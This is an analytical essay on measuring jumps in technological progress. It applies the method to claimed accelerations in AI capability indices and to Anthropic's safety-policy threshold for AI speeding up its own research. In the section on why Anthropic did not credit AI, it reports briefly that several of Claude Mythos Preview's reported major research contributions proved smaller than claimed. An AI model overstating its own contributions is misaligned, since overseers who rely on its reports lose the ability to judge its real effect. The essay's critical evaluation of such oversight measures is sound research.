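| Year | Winner's actual error | Forecast from raw error | Forecast from log error | Forecast from inverse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
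| 2013 | 11.7% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 4.6% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | below zero | 7.3% | 10.1% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | below zero | 4.2% | 8.0% |

Forecasts based on raw error were too optimistic from the start. They were the most accurate in 2014, but from 2015 they were impossible because they fell below zero. Forecasts based on log error were too pessimistic throughout, but were more accurate than those based on inverse error every year. This makes the four-year figure for AlexNet somewhat more credible than the others. On log error, progress from 2012 to 2017 averaged 4.5 times the pace of 2010–2011, almost as fast as the AlexNet step. AlexNet therefore looks more like the first year of a faster trend than a single leap ahead of the old one, though nobody could have known this from the data in 2012.

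Researchers can also justify a scale by relating it to a known input. If experiments had shown that, for every method then in use, each doubling of the number of training images cut the error rate by the same fraction, equal steps in log error would correspond to equal numbers of doublings. A researcher could then defend the log scale without looking at any dates, and could state AlexNet's gain as the number of doublings the older methods would have needed to match it. Someone could still object that the millionth image and the thousandth should count equally, which would favour a different scale. But the dispute would be about images, which both sides can count, and the relationship between images and error would rest on experiments that could have contradicted it.

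A third requirement follows from the Great Eastern. Researchers shouldn't use a scale to show that there was no jump if no possible result on that scale could have counted as one. They can check this beforehand by working out the largest discontinuity the scale allows. If that is 11 years, a result below 12 years was guaranteed and is not evidence of smooth progress.

A scale can be close to a straight line and still be implausible, so closeness alone can't decide which scales to admit. Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of non-linearity is 0 when all the steps on a scale are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range. For error rates between 28% and 16%, in steps of one point, the inverse error scores about 0.10 and the inverse cube about 0.20. A scale that treats the two steps between 28% and 26% as a little under half the size of the others scores only about 0.07, which makes it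 closer to raw error than the inverse error is. With the record rounded to 28, 26 and 16%, that scale raises AlexNet from 5 years of progress to 11, and so to a ten-year discontinuity. But nobody would propose it, because it bends exactly where the old record stood.

Kaiser and Lepinteur ignored where on a scale the uneven steps fall because they had no evidence about it for happiness. For a jump, that location matters most. A limit on non-linearity is therefore useful alongside a list of justified scales, but it is a poor substitute for the list.

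### What to report

A researcher who takes this position should publish the list of scales, with a reason for each, before measuring the advance. For a past event, the researcher can instead fix the list using only data from before the event, or take it unchanged from work on another technology. The result should be a range that names the scale behind each end. AlexNet's range is 2.9 years (raw error) to 5.7 years (inverse error). The Great Eastern's range is 11 to 1,787 years, so the claim that it was at least ten years ahead holds on every scale in the table, but the claim that it was centuries ahead does not.

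It also helps to report how extreme a scale must be to reverse the conclusion, such as the power of 2.6 for AlexNet. Readers who disagree with the list of plausible scales can then check whether their preferred scale is more extreme. The report also needs a separate allowance for data errors, because their effect can be much larger or smaller than that of the scale. For AlexNet, changing one earlier result by 1.2 points mattered more than choosing between raw and inverse error.

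A claim that there was no jump should have to hold on every plausible scale, just as a claim that there was one does. Otherwise a sceptic could dismiss any jump by adding a scale on which it disappears. The warships show eleven discontinuities against an exponential trend and none against a hyperbolic one. The hyperbola's poor forecasting record is a reason not to count it as plausible. If someone has a good reason to keep it, researchers can't tell from the data whether those ships were jumps, and they should say so instead of reporting the count from either trend.

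## Two claimed accelerations put to the test: April 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview

Researchers can check a verdict on AlexNet or the first nuclear weapons against what came later. Claims about the present pace of AI are harder to check, and two of them have been widely influential. Epoch AI holds that progress almost doubled in speed in April 2024. Two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, had steepened the company's own trend. Both claims are stated as a ratio of slopes on ECI or a close copy of it.

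### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier series and estimated from the data where they met, which was April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, a slope ratio of 1.95. On the published ECI scale, those rates are about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after it. That analysis uses data from December 2021 onward, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

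The early data set the baseline. When Ho and colleagues added their sparse results from before 2023, the ratio fell to 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

Time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. METR's original paper suggested that the doubling time had shortened from seven months to four in 2024, which makes the slope on a log axis 1.75 times as steep. Epoch AI fitted METR's data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The estimates of the speedup therefore range from 1.4 to 1.95 times, and two of them rely on METR's time-horizon measurements. Other scales add little, because even a steady exponential speeds up in raw hours, and an ordinal scale can't be used to compare the rates of progress in the two periods.

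Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated models. When the pace of simulated progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. When the pace never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They also counted a change as an acceleration only if the ratio passed 2, and the ratio in the real data was just below that, at 1.95.

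Even a full alarm would be modest evidence. Suppose someone puts the chance of a real acceleration at 50%, and the method always detects one when it happens. With a false alarm rate of 38%, an alarm should raise their estimate to 72%. A second alarm from an independent, equally reliable measure would raise it to 87%. METR's time horizons seem independent, since ECI doesn't use data on how long tasks take, but the two measures could still share a flaw.

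### Whether the scale bent instead

People who doubt that ECI has equal units have another explanation, that the models improved steadily while the tests changed. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models of similar ability more sharply than older benchmarks do, so the same improvement raises scores on them by more.

Steeper benchmarks don't distort ECI if its fit estimates their slopes correctly. Suppose the best models gain a steady 8 points a year, and a new benchmark has a true slope of 0.15. The logit of their scores on it then rises by 1.2 a year. If the fit puts the slope at 0.08, those scores look like a gain of 15 points a year, which suggests an acceleration even though the true rate hasn't changed.

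There is some reason to expect errors in that direction, because the fit includes a penalty that pulls its estimates toward zero, with the most effect where data are thin. The newer benchmarks come out about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones with the penalty and about twice as steep without it. If the second figure is more accurate, the index overstates gains on newer benchmarks by about a third relative to gains on older ones. Correcting for that would cut a slope ratio of 1.9 to about 1.4. This calculation is rough because the penalty also affects the models' scores.

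A second version of the explanation is that the new benchmarks changed what the index measures. The benchmarks that arrived around 2024 mostly tested maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. These are the strengths of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 and which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding such tests gives these skills more weight in the index's measure of "general capability". Rescaling cannot correct for this, because the new mixture of skills can also change the order of the models.

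METR's suite may have a similar break between two kinds of task. The easiest quarter of its tasks come from a set of short, single-step software actions, and most of the rest from a set of longer projects. Suppose a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, a gain of 0.75 logits. On a project of 20 such steps, with independent errors, its success rate rises from 12% to 36%, a gain of 1.4 logits. Because METR fits one curve to both kinds of task, a model that improves steadily will seem to speed up as it moves from the first kind to the second.

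Some of METR's results fit this account. The share of tasks that the best models complete started to climb faster at about 25%, near the join between the two sets. A trend fitted to the longer tasks alone is steeper than the published one. Oddly, changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes also lowers its estimated time horizon by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

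Epoch AI compared the trend on four metrics. Three of them sped up: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from several maths benchmarks. WeirdML, the gradual machine-learning benchmark, did not. A sceptic would expect that, since WeirdML is one test throughout, with no switch from old benchmarks to new ones. The maths index contains only one benchmark from before 2024, and that benchmark's slope is 30 to 40% lower than those of the others. The index's acceleration also looks smaller than ECI's, which would make sense if the change in slope between old and new benchmarks caused both. But that comparison is a judgment from a chart, and a single benchmark like WeirdML could easily miss a real change.

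The strongest evidence for Epoch AI's claim is that the break has a plausible cause, the arrival of reasoning models. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models best predicted held-out data on the three accelerating metrics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In a later fit, Epoch AI estimated gains of 14 points a year for the frontier since September 2024 and 6 for non-reasoning models.

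This counts against a simple stretch of the scale. A stretch would affect every model that reaches a given score, whoever built it and however it works, whereas a new training method changes the pace only from a certain date and only for the models that use it. The evidence from OpenAI alone is less clear. On Ho and colleagues' scores, its non-reasoning models gained 0.15 units a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 0.40 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. A stretched scale would also produce this speedup, but three models are weak evidence, and GPT-4.5 may simply have been a larger step.

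The two lines also can't rule out a tilt, which would favour reasoning models in this way. Ho and colleagues did check the tests behind ECI by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two months of progress at the recent pace and could easily be chance. Companies therefore probably didn't create the acceleration by training for the tests they advertise. The comparison doesn't address the tilt, because both groups contain reasoning tests.

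AI progress probably did speed up in 2024. The size of the speedup is much less certain than the figure of 1.95 makes it look, and any value from 1.2 to 2 would be easy to defend.

### Three breakpoints for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which uses Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic fitted it to results from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both public and internal benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

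Anthropic fitted two lines to only those of its own models that set a new record, placing the breakpoint at each of the three previous models in turn. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card, lists the results.

| Breakpoint | Records after the breakpoint | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 4.28 |

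The last row depends on a single step, from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, to Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April. The fitted slope rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. At the new rate, two months bring a gain of about 11 points, which would have taken 8.6 months at the old rate. Dividing 8.6 by the 2 months that passed gives a speedup of 4.3 times.

For a single step, the slope ratio is the years of progress divided by the years elapsed, while the discontinuity size is the years of progress minus the years elapsed. The ratio therefore depends heavily on when the company releases its model. If Mythos Preview had come one month after Opus 4.6, the same gain would have given a ratio of 8.6, and after four months it would have given 2.2. The discontinuity would have fallen only from 7.6 months to 4.6. The actual discontinuity was 6.6 months, which is far too small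 to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standards, though half a year may matter to a company racing its rivals.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump, puts it at about 8 points, read off Anthropic's chart. That is six months of progress in two, a ratio of about 3. Measurement error also matters more over a short gap. Suppose capability rose at 15.7 points a year and each score carried an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly what Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro implies. The expected gain over two months would be 2.6 points, and the error in the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A model exactly on trend would then show a ratio of 2 or more about 18% of the time. A gain of 8 points would be 1.9 standard deviations above expectation, which is suggestive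 but not conclusive.

Anthropic refitted the index without particular families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also refitted the index as of each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model would have looked like a break. This second check is the right kind because it could produce a false-alarm rate like Ho and colleagues', but Anthropic didn't publish one. It said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. Most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them help place the model on the index.

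### Why Anthropic didn't credit AI

The slope ratio matters to Anthropic because of a threshold in its safety policy. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The speed-up must come from automating research, not from hiring more people or buying more chips. Anthropic uses the overall slope to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, reasoning that if progress hasn't sped up at all, AI can't have sped it up.

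The slope had risen this time, but Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking the threshold was still uncrossed. One was that staff said human researchers had made the advances behind the model without much help from AI, though Anthropic said this was the claim it could least support in public. Another was that the bend reflected the models that helped build Mythos Preview, so it did not show what Mythos Preview would do for its successors. A third was that several of the model's reported major research contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed when the company followed them up.

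The remaining reason concerns how much productivity gains speed up progress. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about 4 times as productive. Anthropic argued that this would less than double overall progress, because experiments also need computing power, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a power of productivity, that implies an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports, thought a fourfold uplift would mean 1.75 times the progress. That implies an exponent of 0.40, and a doubling would then take only a 5.6-fold uplift.

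The survey was weak evidence because it was an informal poll and one of its questions gave an example figure that could have influenced the answers. METR (2026) had objected to the survey in Anthropic's previous risk report on similar grounds, including its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

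### After Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was close to the earlier trend. Anthropic had fitted that trend, 13.6 points a year, to models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview's lead came from its greater size. The next model, Opus 4.8, didn't pass Mythos Preview either, according to Anthropic (2026).

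Neither model affected the slope ratio, because the calculation includes only models that set a record. This rule therefore excluded evidence that the pace hadn't changed, but only temporarily. Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points is about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year, so the old trend would have caught up with it by September 2026. If Mythos Preview was a one-off, the records after that should have been close to the old line.

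thezvi reports estimated speed-ups of at least 1.5 times in September's system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher mainly because it included stronger models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

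According to Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, METR found that AECI scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. A single lucky jump the size of Mythos Preview's doesn't comfortably explain the faster year, though two such jumps would. By a rough calculation, if Anthropic had kept its old pace all year and gained 5.8 extra points once, it would have gained about 21 points. That is 1.4 times the old pace, just below METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

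The baseline is also open to doubt. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the ratio fell to 1.4. That figure is more accurate if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025, since some of its later gain was then catching up, but it is too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check.

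Catching up is the only part of this that researchers could measure on any scale. They would compare how long Anthropic and the earlier leader each took to cross the same range of scores.

### Two years of progress in one

Suppose a company's models improve at a perfectly steady 15 ECI points a year, with 5 points to each doubling of the time horizon. The horizon doubles three times a year, so it grows eightfold. If it stands at H hours on a chosen date, it was H ÷ 64 two years earlier and will be 8H a year later. The two slopes in hours are

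before: (H − H ÷ 64) ÷ 2 = 0.49H a year

after: 8H − H = 7H a year

The slope ratio is 7 ÷ 0.49, or about 14. Measured in hours, the company has made 14 years of progress in one year, although nothing about it has changed. Using the same conversion, the table also gives METR's figures for Anthropic, which are 15 points a year before the date and 29 after it.

| Scale | Slope ratio, steady progress | Slope ratio, 15 then 29 points a year |
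|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 1 | 1.9 |
| Logarithm of the time horizon | 1 | 1.9 |
| Square root of the time horizon | 4.2 | 15 |
| Time horizon in hours | 14 | 111 |

Measuring progress in hours can also hide a sharp slowdown. For the ratio in hours to reach 2, the horizon would only have to grow from H to 1.98H in the year after the date. That is one doubling of the horizon, or about 5 ECI points, which is a third of the old pace but would count as twice the progress in hours. A 2× threshold therefore means nothing unless the scale is specified.

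In practice, Anthropic measures progress on AECI, and METR followed it, so both treat equal steps on a fitted logit scale as equal progress. This choice is reasonable and probably the best available, because ECI and log hours agree on it. But the policy's wording, two years of AI research progress in one year, doesn't name a scale.

Published versions of the claim use different starting periods. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote a version with dates, in which the past year's progress equals that from October 2023 to October 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the pace from 2024 to the middle of 2025. An older METR announcement, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*,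 describes "many years of progress at the current rate being compressed into months", where the current rate depends on when one reads it.

How much Anthropic appears to have sped up depends heavily on the starting period. Epoch AI found that the field gained 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. At 29 points a year, Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as it did in 2025, but 3.6 times as fast as the whole field did before April 2024. The second comparison assumes that AECI and ECI points are about the same size, which nobody has shown. If the 2024 break came partly from the scale, Anthropic's figure could contain the same kind of error. If a policy always compared the pace with the previous year's, a company that doubled its speed and stayed there would pass the threshold once, then look normal.

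METR's dated version is the safest of these. METR claims that the gap from October 2023 to October 2025 is about equal to the gap from October 2025 to October 2026. Someone who distrusts ECI's units can still judge whether that is plausible by looking at what the models could do on each date, which isn't possible with an undated claim like "2×".

Even with the scale and dates fixed, it is uncertain how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project converted this into a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone (2 raised to the power 0.8), which is less than a doubling. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3, and the same calculation then gives 1.2 or 2.4 from AI, so its range runs from clearly below Anthropic's threshold to clearly above it. Staff polls can't narrow that range much.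 In October, employees estimated an uplift of about 12 times, which would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 using Anthropic's exponent or 2.7 using Greenblatt's, and METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence.

### Which re-analyses would settle the claims

For April 2024, the most useful test would be to run the old and new models on one fixed set of questions, from easy to very hard, and publish every answer. A bend in the results then could not come from joining different tests or from a tilt toward newer ones. Many older models are still available, so the main obstacle is money. Ho and colleagues' simulations could also be rerun with benchmarks that get steeper over time while the models improve steadily. If the method often found ratios near 1.95, the published figure would be weak evidence of a real acceleration. If it rarely found more than 1.2, steepening benchmarks would be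 an unlikely explanation for that figure. METR could fit separate curves to its short tasks and its longer projects and see whether the change of pace remains.

The Mythos Preview claim needs data that only Anthropic has. The company could publish the AECI score and completion date of each record-setting model, released or not, so that the time between completion and launch wouldn't alter the slope. It could also report how often its check on past releases would have found a break, and require at least three records after a breakpoint before quoting a ratio. An independent measure would help most. The blog post converted the 8.6 months of progress into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. METR's data put the frontier at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, but its test suite couldn't measure reliably above 16 hours. Testing Mythos Preview on enough tasks that take people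 a week or more would show which figure was closer.

Re-analysis cannot settle whether the policy threshold has been met until Anthropic decides how to measure it. The company would have to name the index, the starting period and the way it divides credit between people and AI, ideally before it sees the next result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).
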